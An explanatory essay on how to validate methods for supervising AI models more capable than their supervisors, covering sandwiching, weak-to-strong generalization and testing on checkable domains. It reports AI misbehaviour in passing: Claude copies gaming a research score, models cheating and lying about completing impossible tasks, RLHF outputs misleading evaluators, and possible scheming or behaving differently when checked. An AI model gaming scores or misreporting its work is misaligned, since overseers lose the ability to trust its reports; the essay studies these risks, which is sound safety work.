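# At what capability level do reliable labels for testing AI supervision run out?

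## Supervising a model that is better than its supervisor

Companies that build large AI models have begun to use them for research, including research into whether the next model will be safe. Suppose one company asks its current model to assess the successor. The model runs two hundred experiments and writes a report concluding that the successor is very probably not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Reviewers at the company read the report, repeat some of the experiments and find no mistake, but they still do not know whether the conclusion is right.

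In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how such a report could be badly wrong even if the model that wrote it sabotaged nothing. Nobody can safely test the successor by giving it real power, so the experiments have to measure stand-ins, such as answers on honesty tests, signals inside the network and the behaviour of weaker models. Someone then has to judge how well the stand-ins predict what the successor would do with real power. They also have to combine the evidence, and two hundred experiments that share one bad assumption are much weaker evidence than two hundred independent ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on both tasks. Training can make this worse, because if developers reward a model for research that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain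 will mostly be ones reviewers miss.

Parts of this already happen. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that spent a combined 800 hours on a problem in alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic could tell which ideas worked because it had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score, and it concedes that most alignment problems are much less neat. Some copies still gamed the score. One was supposed to get another model to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but it ran the code against tests and read off the answers instead. Anthropic's staff caught this and disqualified the result. They also warn that later models may produce ideas that people cannot verify, which they call "alien science".

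Researchers usually describe the difference between Anthropic's neat problem and the safety report as crisp versus fuzzy. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks them, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost everyone can recognize a photograph of a bus, though hardly anyone could write down what makes it one. The trouble is with fuzzy tasks that people judge badly.

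### Right answers and recorded answers

The ground truth of a task is its correct answer, which does not depend on the model or whoever supervises it. For example, the rules of Go determine who won a finished game. Ground truth can exist even when nobody has access to it. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about supervising AI on hard tasks, described it as "out there somewhere", with people building various proxies for it. The question of whether an AI agent harmed somebody during a long series of actions usually has a correct answer, but the person reading the log may not be able to find it.

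A label is a recorded judgement of what the right answer is, or of how good an output is, and it can be wrong. In everyday machine learning, people tend to treat labels as the right answers themselves. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, Ng refers to human-made labels that "constitute ground truth" even where human labellers fall well short of perfect accuracy, though he advises redefining such labels so that people vary less. This habit does little harm when the task is labelling photographs of cats, but more when it is judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, and estimated how often two researchers would prefer the same proposal from a pair. The estimate was 53% before the researchers talked to each other, barely above the 50% or so expected by chance. It rose to 77% on a final set of 92 pairs,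 after discussion and after the team had dropped every pair without a confident judgement and a clear gap in scores. Those 92 labels are much better than the raw ones, but they still record which proposal researchers prefer, which may not be the one that would have led to better research.

Developers use labels for training and validation. In training, they adjust the model until its outputs match the labels or earn high ratings. In validation, they check a method against labels or measurements kept out of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, uses people's ratings of outputs as training labels and reinforces whatever they rate highly.

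*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows what happens without validation. The researchers trained models with RLHF, then measured how often human evaluators approved of the output and how often it was correct. Approval rose by 14.3% on programming tasks, and by 9.4% and 6.0% in two versions of a question-answering task, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong answers as right. The researchers could detect this only because they had the correct answers, and a developer who watched only the approval ratings would have recorded a success.

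Validation labels have to be better than the training labels, or at least wrong in different places. If the same people write both sets, both will contain their blind spots, and a model that has copied those blind spots will score perfectly. Good labels also become less useful for validation when they are reused. A team that checks its method against the same answers fifty times and adjusts it after each check has in effect begun to train on them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that they looked at the true answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks throughout the project.

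### Why the labeller normally has to be the better one

For most of machine learning's history, researchers could assume they would have good labels because they worked on tasks that people already did well. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide for practitioners, gives accurate labels as a reason to prefer such tasks: people recognize cats easily, so they can label pictures of cats very accurately. *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a forum post by Ansh from December 2023, says that supervised learning relies heavily on a labeller who is more capable than the model, and that plain supervision becomes steadily less effective as models surpass the labeller.

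If someone labelling pictures of cats makes random mistakes on one picture in ten, a model given enough pictures still learns what cats look like, because the mistakes follow no pattern. But a labeller who lacks the skill to judge the hard cases gets them wrong in the same direction each time, because they keep making the same misjudgement. A capable model can learn that pattern as readily as any other. Burns and colleagues say the errors in their own experiments depend on the particular example and are much harder to correct for than uniform noise.

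The paper gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. RLHF would need a human reviewer to judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, and whether the model answers questions about it honestly, but the reviewer could not reliably tell. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a plain-language account of the same work, calls humans in this position "weak supervisors".

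In a footnote, Ansh mentions a partial solution, which is for the labeller to label only the cases they are confident about and leave the model to work out the rest. This keeps bad labels out of training, but it leaves no labels for the cases that raised the concern, so how the model behaves on them remains unknown.

### Two kinds of response

Scalable oversight refers to methods that strengthen the supervisor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the phrase to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Most of the methods use AI to help the supervisor. In debate, two copies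 of a model argue for and against an answer and a person judges between them. A critic model points out flaws in another model's work. Other schemes break a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. All of them rely on the assumption that judging work is easier than producing it. For example, a reviewer who would never have found a bug may confirm it quickly once a critic points to the line. The critic needs supervision too, but judging a criticism should be easier still, so the step can be repeated. Whether this keeps working as models improve is an open question, and as of October 2026 *Comprehension Audits* reported no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

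In weak-to-strong generalization, a term from Burns and colleagues, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and ends up doing better than the supervisor. The method relies on the model's abilities instead of improving the supervisor. The argument for it is that a large model has already acquired most of the relevant skill from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to draw that skill out. The danger is that the model learns to give the answer the supervisor would give instead of the right answer, because imitating the supervisor fits the labels better wherever the supervisor errs. In the first experiments, with small models supervising large ones, the large models usually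 outperformed their supervisors, though by much less on some tasks than on others.

The two approaches combine easily, and Ansh thinks researchers should treat them as one direction. In one of his examples, a person compares two answers from a model using the model's own criticisms of both, and the developers then train only on the comparisons the person felt sure about. The criticisms strengthen the supervisor, while dropping the doubtful comparisons leaves the model to generalize from the rest.

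### Sandwiching

These methods are hard to test because supervisors only need them when they can't tell good work from bad on the task, and it is then hard to see how they would know whether a method had worked. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed working on the problem in advance, using models that outperform some people but not everyone. Its example was health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of text about illness, so it could plausibly have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it produced the sort of thing a random internet user might write. The question was whether people who knew less medicine than GPT-3 could get its best advice out of it, and how they would know that they had.

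Cotra suggested "sandwiching" the model between people who are less capable than it at a task and experts who are more capable. The less capable group has to get the model to perform as well as it would under the experts' guidance. For example, people who cannot program might train a model to write short programs, or people who speak only English might train one to translate into French. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits Irving and Askell with an earlier version of the idea in 2019.

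Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experimental design and ran a first small trial, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Under the full design, the non-experts may question the model, retrain it or have it criticize itself, but they may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. Once the non-experts are convinced that the model performs well, the experts compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts were fooled, the researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt without a final check by experts, because that check won't be available for a model better than every expert.

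The experts in a sandwiching experiment are there as an answer key. Something else can take their place, and in their own trial Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice tests with known answers. But an answer key of some sort there has to be. The same goes for weak-to-strong experiments, as the arithmetic makes plain. Burns and colleagues score a method by the "performance gap recovered":

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

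Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak supervisor's labels, "supervisor" is the weak supervisor's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on true answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the method has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. All three numbers are measured against ground truth, and the ceiling also requires ground truth for training. Burns and colleagues note in a footnote that ground-truth labels will not be available for tasks that superhuman models can solve but humans cannot evaluate.

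In an appendix, Cotra asks what to do once a model beats all humans at some fuzzy task, such as picking stocks, and no reference model trained on true answers exists for comparison. She starts by assuming that methods that worked for many subjects, and for supervisors at many skill levels, would probably keep working as models go from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. That seems reasonable for such a small step, but much less so for a model far above the best humans. She also suggests further checks, including giving AI assistance to the experts as well as the novices, and comparing the model with one trained on hindsight about which stocks rose over a year. She doubts that outcomes will always be a reliable check, because a strong enough system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure them.

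In his July 2024 talk, Leike said researchers had measured progress either by looking at outcomes, such as running a piece of code to see what it does, or by paying someone more expert for better labels, as in sandwiching. He said of both methods that "of course, they're not going to scale". He argued that at some point there will be nobody left to hire who knows better than the model. He added that many questions have no good outcome test, or have one that nobody should want to run. For example, researchers should find out whether an agent's plan would harm someone before the agent carries it out. The task he most wanted to supervise, alignment research done by AI, often has no ground truth labels of any kind.

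That leaves open when reliable labels run out, and "at some point" could mean a level of ability that models have already passed or one far beyond them. The answer depends largely on how different a substitute task may be from the one that needs supervision. A developer doesn't need the right answers for the safety report itself if some other kind of task is hard enough, resembles it closely enough and has answers that people can check. The developer can test the supervision method on that task, with the same model, and then use it on the report. In a forum comment from December 2023, someone guessed that such checkable tasks run out at around "moderately superhuman" ability, and marked the guess as uncertain.

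## The case for testing supervision methods on similar, checkable domains

The comment was a reply to Zvi Mowshowitz, who discussed OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments in the December 2023 issue of his weekly AI newsletter, *AI #43: Functional Discoveries*. Mowshowitz found the results unsurprising. He cared about whether such methods would keep working as models became more capable, and he was "deeply skeptical" that they would where it mattered.

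The commenter answered that developers may not have to assume that a supervision method tested on weak models will work on strong ones. They can test the method on the powerful model they mean to use if they can find tasks that are very similar to the ones they care about and just as hard, but for which they know the right answers or have some other measurement kept out of training. The method then only has to carry over from those tasks to very similar ones.

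An experiment can differ from real use in its model, its supervisor and its tasks. OpenAI's experiments used stand-ins for all three. A model about as capable as GPT-2 stood in for the human supervisor, GPT-4 stood in for the future model, and the tasks had known answers. The commenter's test uses the real model and can use real supervisors, so only the tasks have to differ.

The commenter was probably Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The commenter promised a post comparing OpenAI's work with their own earlier research, and Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and Buck Shlegeris published such a post two days later, according to GreaterWrong (2023), an alternative site for reading the forum.

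### The string theory test

The commenter's example of a target domain is theoretical alignment work, meaning arguments about how AI systems will behave that nobody can yet settle by experiment. As a stand-in, the commenter proposes string theory, a branch of physics that treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. It is mathematically very demanding, and few people are qualified to judge it. The commenter suggests withholding string theory experts and testing whether a supervision method can get a model to reproduce important results without them.

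To run such a test, a developer might recruit able people who are not string theorists, such as mathematicians from other fields. They should be about as far out of their depth in string theory as the company's reviewers are when they read the model's alignment research. One group tries to get correct derivations from the model using one supervision method, such as debate. A similar group then tries using another, such as training only on the judgements the supervisors feel sure about. String theorists take no part until both groups have finished, and then judge which of the accepted derivations are right. If the supervisors using debate accepted far fewer wrong derivations, the developer uses debate for the alignment work.

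This is a case of sandwiching, as the commenter says. Cotra and Bowman's group proposed sandwiching mainly as practice for a later problem. Here the developer runs it on a model shortly before relying on that model, and uses the result to decide how to rely on it.

The important results of string theory are in textbooks that the model was trained on. If it reproduces a derivation from memory, supervising it is easier than supervising new research, and the method looks better than it is. The test needs results that experts know but that are absent from the model's training data. Mathematicians have since built a test of this kind. Anthropic (2026), in a February roundup of AI research, describes First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from fields such as algebraic topology and stochastic analysis. The people who proposed the problems knew the solutions but had not published them.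 OpenAI reported solving six of the ten.

First Proof measures how well models do mathematics, not how well people supervise them, but a developer could adapt it to test supervision. Mathematicians from unrelated fields would use the supervision method being tested to help them judge which of the model's proofs were correct, and the mathematicians who proposed the problems would then grade those judgments. The drawback is that First Proof has only ten problems, and once the solutions are public, later models will have trained on them.

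The experts also have to be good enough to judge the work. *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a blog post about a 2026 result in theoretical physics, quotes the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who was spending a year at OpenAI, on how he got the result. Craig proposed a strategy for extending an earlier theorem. After the strategy went through several rounds with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and outside experts, they arrived at a proof led by Astra. Specialists could therefore still contribute to this kind of work, which is encouraging for the string theory test. But the test needs stronger evidence, because held-out experts would have to judge a finished proof they had no part in.

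### What has to be true

The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. A method that works on the similar domains will also work on the target domain.
2. Such domains exist at the model's level of ability.
3. There are enough of them to tell a good method from a lucky one.
4. The model does not deliberately behave differently where people can check its work.

The commenter and Ansh, whose post appeared the same month, both say these tests could mislead if the last assumption fails. The commenter would use a different approach for models that might violate it.

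### Hard tasks that people can check

The commenter's plan would have a serious problem from the start if domains fell on a single scale of difficulty. People would be able to do the tasks in the easiest domains, only evaluate the work in harder ones, and do neither in the hardest, so every checkable domain would be easier than the target.

Ansh thinks this picture is wrong and gives cryptography as an example. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as difficult as making advanced AI safe, and people may be better at it simply because far more labour has gone into it. If so, people can check work in cryptography but not in alignment mostly because of the two fields' histories, and a developer can hope to find checkable work as hard as anything in alignment. Ansh also thinks the fields are similar in substance, since both need designs that hold up against an adversary. Ansh acknowledges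 in a footnote that they do not know cryptography well and may be wrong.

Ansh therefore recommends training models on demanding subjects where humans can supervise well, and hoping that what they learn carries over to AI safety. This relies on domain generalization, in which the subject changes but the difficulty stays roughly the same. Ansh supposes that many people instead imagine training a model on safety research with whatever weak supervision humans can give, and hoping that it generalizes well from there. That relies on difficulty generalization, in which what a model learns on easier tasks carries over to harder ones. Ansh expects domain generalization to be easier, and quite likely enough for most of the work of showing that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) is safe. Difficulty generalization will be necessary eventually, but probably only after such systems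 exist, by which time researchers may have made a lot of progress.

Another footnote shows how much this depends on what the safety work involves. Ansh imagines something like a move from cryptography to another field of computer science. If the move were more like one from cryptography to population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, Ansh would probably expect domain generalization to be the harder kind of generalization.

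The two posts are not independent. Ansh credits "Buck, Ryan, and Fabien" with substantial help in the drafting, and GreaterWrong attributes the promised follow-up to Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Roger.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that historical accident explains why people can check cryptography but not alignment. They argue that sciences make progress despite poor individual judgement because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. This correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields like psychology. In alignment, the decisive test of an over-optimistic safety assessment may be the deployment of a dangerous model, and more labour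 would not remove that obstacle.

Cryptographers can publish a scheme and invite attacks before anyone relies on it. A working attack proves the scheme insecure, but ten years without one only make security more likely. A cryptographic testbed would therefore have excellent labels for broken designs and weaker ones for sound designs. This is a problem because the claim in a safety report is that nothing is wrong, which is the kind of claim with weaker labels.

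Ansh's main point still holds. A task can be very hard and still be checkable, so a model's rising ability does not by itself use up the supply of test domains. But the features that make cryptography checkable, such as precise definitions and decisive attacks, may also be why a supervision method works there. A critic model that looks for attacks has a clear task in cryptography, but a much vaguer one when assessing whether an honesty test predicts how a model would behave with real power.

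Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise with each generation of AI agents, as the agents design more elaborate experiments and there are more kinds of misbehaviour to rule out. If they are right, a method that a developer validated only once would soon be relying on difficulty generalization, well before Ansh expects. The commenter would instead repeat the test with each new model, on domains hard enough for that model, which is a good solution as long as the developer can find such domains. The commenter grants that they will run out at some capability level, after which the developer will have to rely on difficulty generalization or some other kind of evidence.

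### From the test domain to the target

The commenter thinks a supervision method that works in a hard, checkable domain will probably also work on a very similar target, provided it has held up across several test domains. The commenter doesn't argue for this judgement at length.

Results from existing methods give some reason for caution. Greenblatt, Roger and Shlegeris (2023), in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, point out that OpenAI's researchers found no technique that reliably improved results. Training the strong model to be confident as well as to match its supervisor's labels sometimes raised accuracy on some tasks. Greenblatt and his co-authors take these results as some evidence that no technique works robustly in general, and they see another team's work on transferring oversight to hard-to-measure domains as weak evidence for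 the same conclusion.

If the performance of supervision methods varies this much across domains, testing them becomes more important, because a developer who picks one on general reputation will often pick badly. But the variation also makes success in one domain weaker evidence of success in another, so the developer needs some idea of why a method worked and whether that reason applies to the target domain.

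The confidence technique shows what such a reason might look like. As Greenblatt, Roger and Shlegeris describe it, the hope is that the strong model has a very prominent internal representation of what is true and a weaker one of what its supervisor will say, so training for confidence would favour the truth. They think this could easily fail in models that have learned from human writing, because "what humans think" may be the more prominent of the two. Experts in an established field like string theory are mostly right, so a method that draws out expert opinion would score nearly the same on the string theory test as one that draws out the truth. Alignment theory is young and much of its accepted wisdom may be wrong, so there the two methods could give very different answers. A developer could choose a method for its excellent string theory results that then repeats alignment theory's current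 mistakes.

Greenblatt, Roger and Shlegeris would rather build methods around the special structure of particular problems, and the commenter is also much more hopeful about domain-specific methods than general ones. This is in some tension with the plan to test methods on other domains. If the best methods exploit a peculiarity of the target domain, an equally hard and technical test domain is useful only if it has the same peculiarity.

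A good testbed may also show that no available method works. The commenter thinks methods like debate will be reasonably helpful in some important cases, but finds it very unclear whether they will be sufficient. Testing would at least let the developer find this out before trusting the model with the real task.

### How many domains are enough

Success on a single domain could be luck, so the commenter wants cross-validation across many. The developer tunes the method on all the domains but one, measures it on that one, and repeats this for each domain. The commenter adds that there must be enough domains for the result to be stable.

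In an invented example, a developer tests a supervision method on five domains and measures how many percentage points it adds to the share of correct answers, compared with ordinary supervision. The gains are 8, 5, 11, −2 and 6. The mean gain of 5.6 points looks respectable, but the standard deviation, which measures how much the gains vary across domains, is about 4.8 points.

For the average gain over all domains of this kind, the 95% interval is

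5.6 ± 2.78 × 4.8 / √5, or about −0.4 to 11.6

where 2.78 is the standard multiplier for a sample of five. So the developer cannot quite rule out that the method does nothing on average. But the developer doesn't care much about the average. The method is for one particular target, and the interval for a single new domain is much wider:

5.6 ± 2.78 × 4.8 × √(1 + 1/5), or about −9 to 20

On these figures there is roughly one chance in six that the method would make supervision worse on the target.

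More questions within each domain would not help much. Ten thousand extra questions about string theory would make one of the five scores more precise but would not change the differences between the five. With twenty domains and the same spread, the interval for the average would narrow to about 3.3 to 7.9, so the developer could be fairly sure that the method is good in general. The interval for one new domain would only narrow to about −5 to 16, and even an unlimited number of domains would leave it at about −4 to 15. The remaining width comes from real variation between domains, which the developer can reduce only by finding out what causes it. In this example, the domain that scored −2 is probably the most useful one to study. If the method failed there because the answers were long arguments instead of short results, and the target also consists of long arguments, then the other four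 scores are weak evidence that the method would work on the target.

Even these wide intervals rest on the false assumption that the five domains were drawn at random from a population that includes the target. The developer could only use domains that people can check, which excluded the target. Whatever makes the target uncheckable may also affect how well the method works, and no amount of data from checkable domains will show how.

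When experts already know the answer to a problem, somebody has solved it. Research in the target domain will include questions that nobody can solve yet, perhaps not even the model, and models can behave quite differently on those. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. A developer who tested only on solvable problems would learn little about how well a supervision method catches such cheating and lying.

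The domains may not be independent either. Three neighbouring branches of physics, with similar textbooks and experts, provide less evidence than three independent tests, so counting them as three makes the intervals too narrow. A developer who knows the subjects well can correct for some of this by judgement, but the resulting number then depends partly on the developer's opinion of which domains are similar.

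### Choosing a method and training on the answers

A developer can compare methods and settings on checkable domains, then apply the best to the target, or can train the model directly on the labels from those domains and hope that good behaviour carries over. The commenter is fairly confident about comparing methods and more worried about training, because training involves far more search for anything that raises the score, including flaws in the labels.

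Suppose experts label the answers to a thousand questions and get 30 of them wrong, all because they fall for the same kind of elegant but faulty argument. A developer uses these labels to compare two supervision methods. The answers that supervisors accept are truly right 80% of the time under one method and 72% under the other. The 30 bad labels can move each measured score by at most three points, so the better method still scores higher.

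Now the developer trains the model on the same thousand labels. A model that always gives the right answer matches 970 of them, while one that always gives the experts' answer matches all 1,000, so training rewards the second model more even though the labels are 97% accurate. Hardly anyone would notice on the checkable domains, where the two models agree on nearly everything. But the models could disagree often on the target, where experts may be wrong far more frequently. Cross-validation would not catch the problem if the experts fall for the same faulty arguments in every test domain.

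The commenter's worry about training applies even to models with no hidden aims. Comparing methods could in principle go wrong in the same way if the idea of "what humans would think" were extremely prominent in the model, but the commenter thinks developers can avoid this in practice.

Jan Leike's proposal in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) is more about training than testing. He suggests training a large model to generalize the concept "truth" from questions people can answer to difficult ones they can't, even when the people's answers are less accurate than the model's own could be. Mowshowitz, responding to that post, thought something like this could work if the developer had a rich set of questions, was completely sure of the true answers, and could rule out any other explanation for why those answers won approval. If the data contained even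 a little error, he expected the model to learn what the graders think is right when they see it, which is slightly different from the truth. He did not expect such errors to correct themselves.

Mowshowitz and the commenter disagree about how promising these methods are, but they agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both see flawed labels as a serious danger in training. Mowshowitz also expected the methods to fail in ways that well-designed experiments could reveal. For instance, an experiment could limit the abilities of the people giving feedback so that the problems appear where someone else can confirm them. The commenter wants to use checkable domains for a similar purpose.

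The commenter expects that developers will still need to train on easy cases that people can label with confidence, or the model might not generalize to the target at all. Training is riskiest where the only available checks are ones a model can game. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, note that for complex tasks it can be hard to provide training signals that stay reliable under optimization. The commenter thinks that training on many domains with gameable checks might make a model generalize worse than leaving those domains out. These checks can still be useful for comparing methods, as long as the developer keeps them out of training.

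Comparing methods is safe only if the developer doesn't compare too many. Suppose a developer tries ten methods that do nothing, on five domains with the same spread as before. If the results vary independently, the best of the ten will on average appear to add about 3.3 points. The best of a hundred useless methods will on average appear to add about 5.4, almost exactly what the method in the earlier example achieved. Training selects for a high score much more strongly, because it adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve that score.

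In 2023 it was reasonable to picture a few researchers comparing a handful of supervision methods. In 2026 Anthropic set nine copies of Claude to search for such methods, with the performance gap recovered as their score. When agents can try ideas at that rate, choosing a method starts to involve the kind of search that the commenter worried about in training, and some of the copies did find ways to game the score. A developer who automates the search would need to keep a few domains entirely out of the agents' reach and use them only for a final check. If the developer has five domains and sets two aside, three are left for choosing a method.

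## Which checkable domains are similar enough

The commenter's plan needs test domains that are "very similar" to the target. The commenter says they should match in difficulty but doesn't specify what else has to match. Other work can resemble the safety report on the successor model in subject, difficulty, the kind of judgement needed to tell good work from bad, and the errors the model is inclined to make.

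The test task has to be both hard to do and hard to judge. A quiz on published alignment papers has the right subject but is far too easy. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard enough, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying, so supervisors wouldn't need a special method.

The string theory test probably has the right difficulty, but it requires a different kind of judgement. Someone checking a derivation looks for a step that fails, while someone checking the safety report has to decide how much weight to give each experiment and how far the experiments all depend on the same assumption. Air accident investigators make judgements more like the second kind when they work out a cause from wreckage, recordings and witnesses, although their subject has nothing to do with AI.

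Two domains can match in every other way and still differ in the errors a model is inclined to make. A model that has learned that its developer likes good news may lean towards a reassuring verdict when judging its successor. Hardly anyone at the developer minds how a string theory result comes out, so a supervision method could do well on string theory without having to overcome that bias.

### The same problems with a new temptation

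In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the temptation and kept nearly everything else fixed. They tested methods of getting a language model to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem when shown one correct and one incorrect solution. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. When the researchers edited the prompts so that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that the methods pick up whatever stands out most to the model, and that a character's opinion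 stands out more than punctuation or tense.

They found the same thing with statements from a political fact-checking site. When the prompt was a question about whether a statement was true, nearly all the methods gave answers that tracked the statement's political leaning more closely than its truth.

Test sets can also contain the wrong mix of cases. In real monitoring, almost everything a model does is harmless, whereas researchers usually build test sets with equal numbers of good and bad examples. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on separating malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, after training on examples of which 99% or 100% were safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, only one method scored above 0.75. That method, which had learned from the number comparisons alone, reached 0.87 with the larger of two models but 0.67 with the smaller. This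 difference supports the commenter's advice to run the test on the model one means to use. The team also mixed the maths solutions with political value statements, which have no correct label, and the methods were about as confident on the statements as on the maths.

These experiments show that a developer can match subject, difficulty and kind of judgement almost perfectly and still get a far too optimistic result. They don't show that every supervision method is this fragile, because they used models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and left out weak-to-strong training. The developer could partly fix the problem by adding the temptation on purpose, for example by telling the model in the string theory test which result the supervisors are hoping for. This takes little effort, but it only covers temptations that somebody has thought of.

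### Work that people judge by thinking about it

The kind of judgement is harder to reproduce. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a precise measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Those questions are fuzzier, but new experiments keep correcting the answers. People also have a decent record of checking mathematics. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People judge the work by thinking and arguing about it, and they don't find out afterwards whether they were right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements last much longer than in the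 empirical sciences.

Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on how people can evaluate it, not on how much abstract thought went into it. Einstein's work on relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. He classes a lot of alignment research as normal science, including experiments on whether penalizing a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning stops it from cheating or only hides the intentions. He counts threat models, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can test yet as conceptual.

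Conceptual research has the fewest checkable counterparts, almost by definition. If experiments or proofs could settle a field's questions, the field would count as normal science, and supervisors there would be doing a different job. A developer who moves to a checkable field therefore tends to change the kind of judgement supervisors have to make.

Carlsmith suggests some ways to get labels in domains where answers are hard to check. Analytic philosophers disagree about the big questions but often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, so their judgments on these narrower questions could serve as labels. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a supervision method helps people find them. They could also build a simulated civilization, have models argue about its future, and run the simulation forward to see which were right.

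Each of these would match the target in some respects but not others. Philosophers' verdicts record how good an argument is, and a good argument can have a false conclusion. The labels for planted mistakes are certain, but researchers think up the mistakes, which may look nothing like the ones a capable model makes by itself. The simulation has a definite outcome and could be made too complicated for people to predict, but someone would still have to argue that forecasting a toy society resembles forecasting a real one.

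Most of the two hundred experiments in the safety report are normal science, and a developer could test the supervision of those on experimental work from other fields. The step from the experiments to the verdict is conceptual, and Carlsmith expects any adequate safety case to involve some conceptual work. A developer could therefore have excellent test domains for nearly all the work in the report but none for the step that reaches the verdict.

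### Can anyone validate a proxy?

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks they call "hard-to-supervise", those "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A test domain for such a task has to be both fuzzy and one that people judge badly. Writing is fuzzy, but people judge it fairly reliably, and Bowkis and colleagues think models write well largely because they have learned from that feedback. A developer who sees a supervision method produce good essays therefore learns very little about whether it would produce good safety assessments.

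They then consider training a model on an easier task, the training proxy, and hoping that its skill carries over to the task that matters, the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks seem similar, and a model trained on the proxy might well learn what drives models' behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict bad measurements. The developer can't discover this by checking the model's performance on the true task, because they only used a proxy for lack of such a check. So the developer must either understand generalization well enough to predict the result, or get better at evaluating the true task.

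The argument by Bowkis and colleagues rules out direct measurement but leaves room for testing on similar domains, even though a test domain is a kind of proxy too. If it ruled out all proxies, it would also rule out the research they recommend. They want researchers to experiment on tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, and on finished research that a model hasn't seen, which is close to what the commenter proposed. The commenter's plan relies on a prediction about generalization: if a method works across many hard, checkable domains, it will probably work on one more. How much to trust the plan depends on the evidence that such predictions come true.

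The objection therefore weakens the case for testing in similar domains but doesn't refute it. A good test result can raise a developer's confidence in a method, but it can't guarantee that the method will work in the target domain. The objection is strongest for conceptual work, because every available test domain requires a different kind of judgement from the target. It matters less for experimental work, where a developer may find test domains that match the target in most respects.

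### Whether success in one domain predicts success in another

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) compares this sort of testing to putting aircraft parts in a wind tunnel before a flight. Engineers can trust wind tunnels partly because they have compared the results with real flights. Nobody can make that comparison for the safety report, but researchers can at least test how well one checkable domain predicts another.

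The team built 69 distribution shifts, meaning changes between the data a model learns from and the data it faces later, to test reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Six of the eight categories of shift contained large changes, such as a new skill, harder instructions or another language, but no traps. The other two contained traps. Some tested whether the model would favour responses with humanlike faults such as flattery, and others tested whether it relied on a cue that had happened to accompany the right answers in training.

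Results on the large changes were often impressive. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programming answers scored 84% on US history. But models that did well on these changes also failed on the traps. After training on ordinary instructions, the model preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt included an offer of $100 for disobeying. Across all the shifts, it chose the right response 66% of the time and agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks the more probable text. It had apparently learned something that usually accompanies following instructions.

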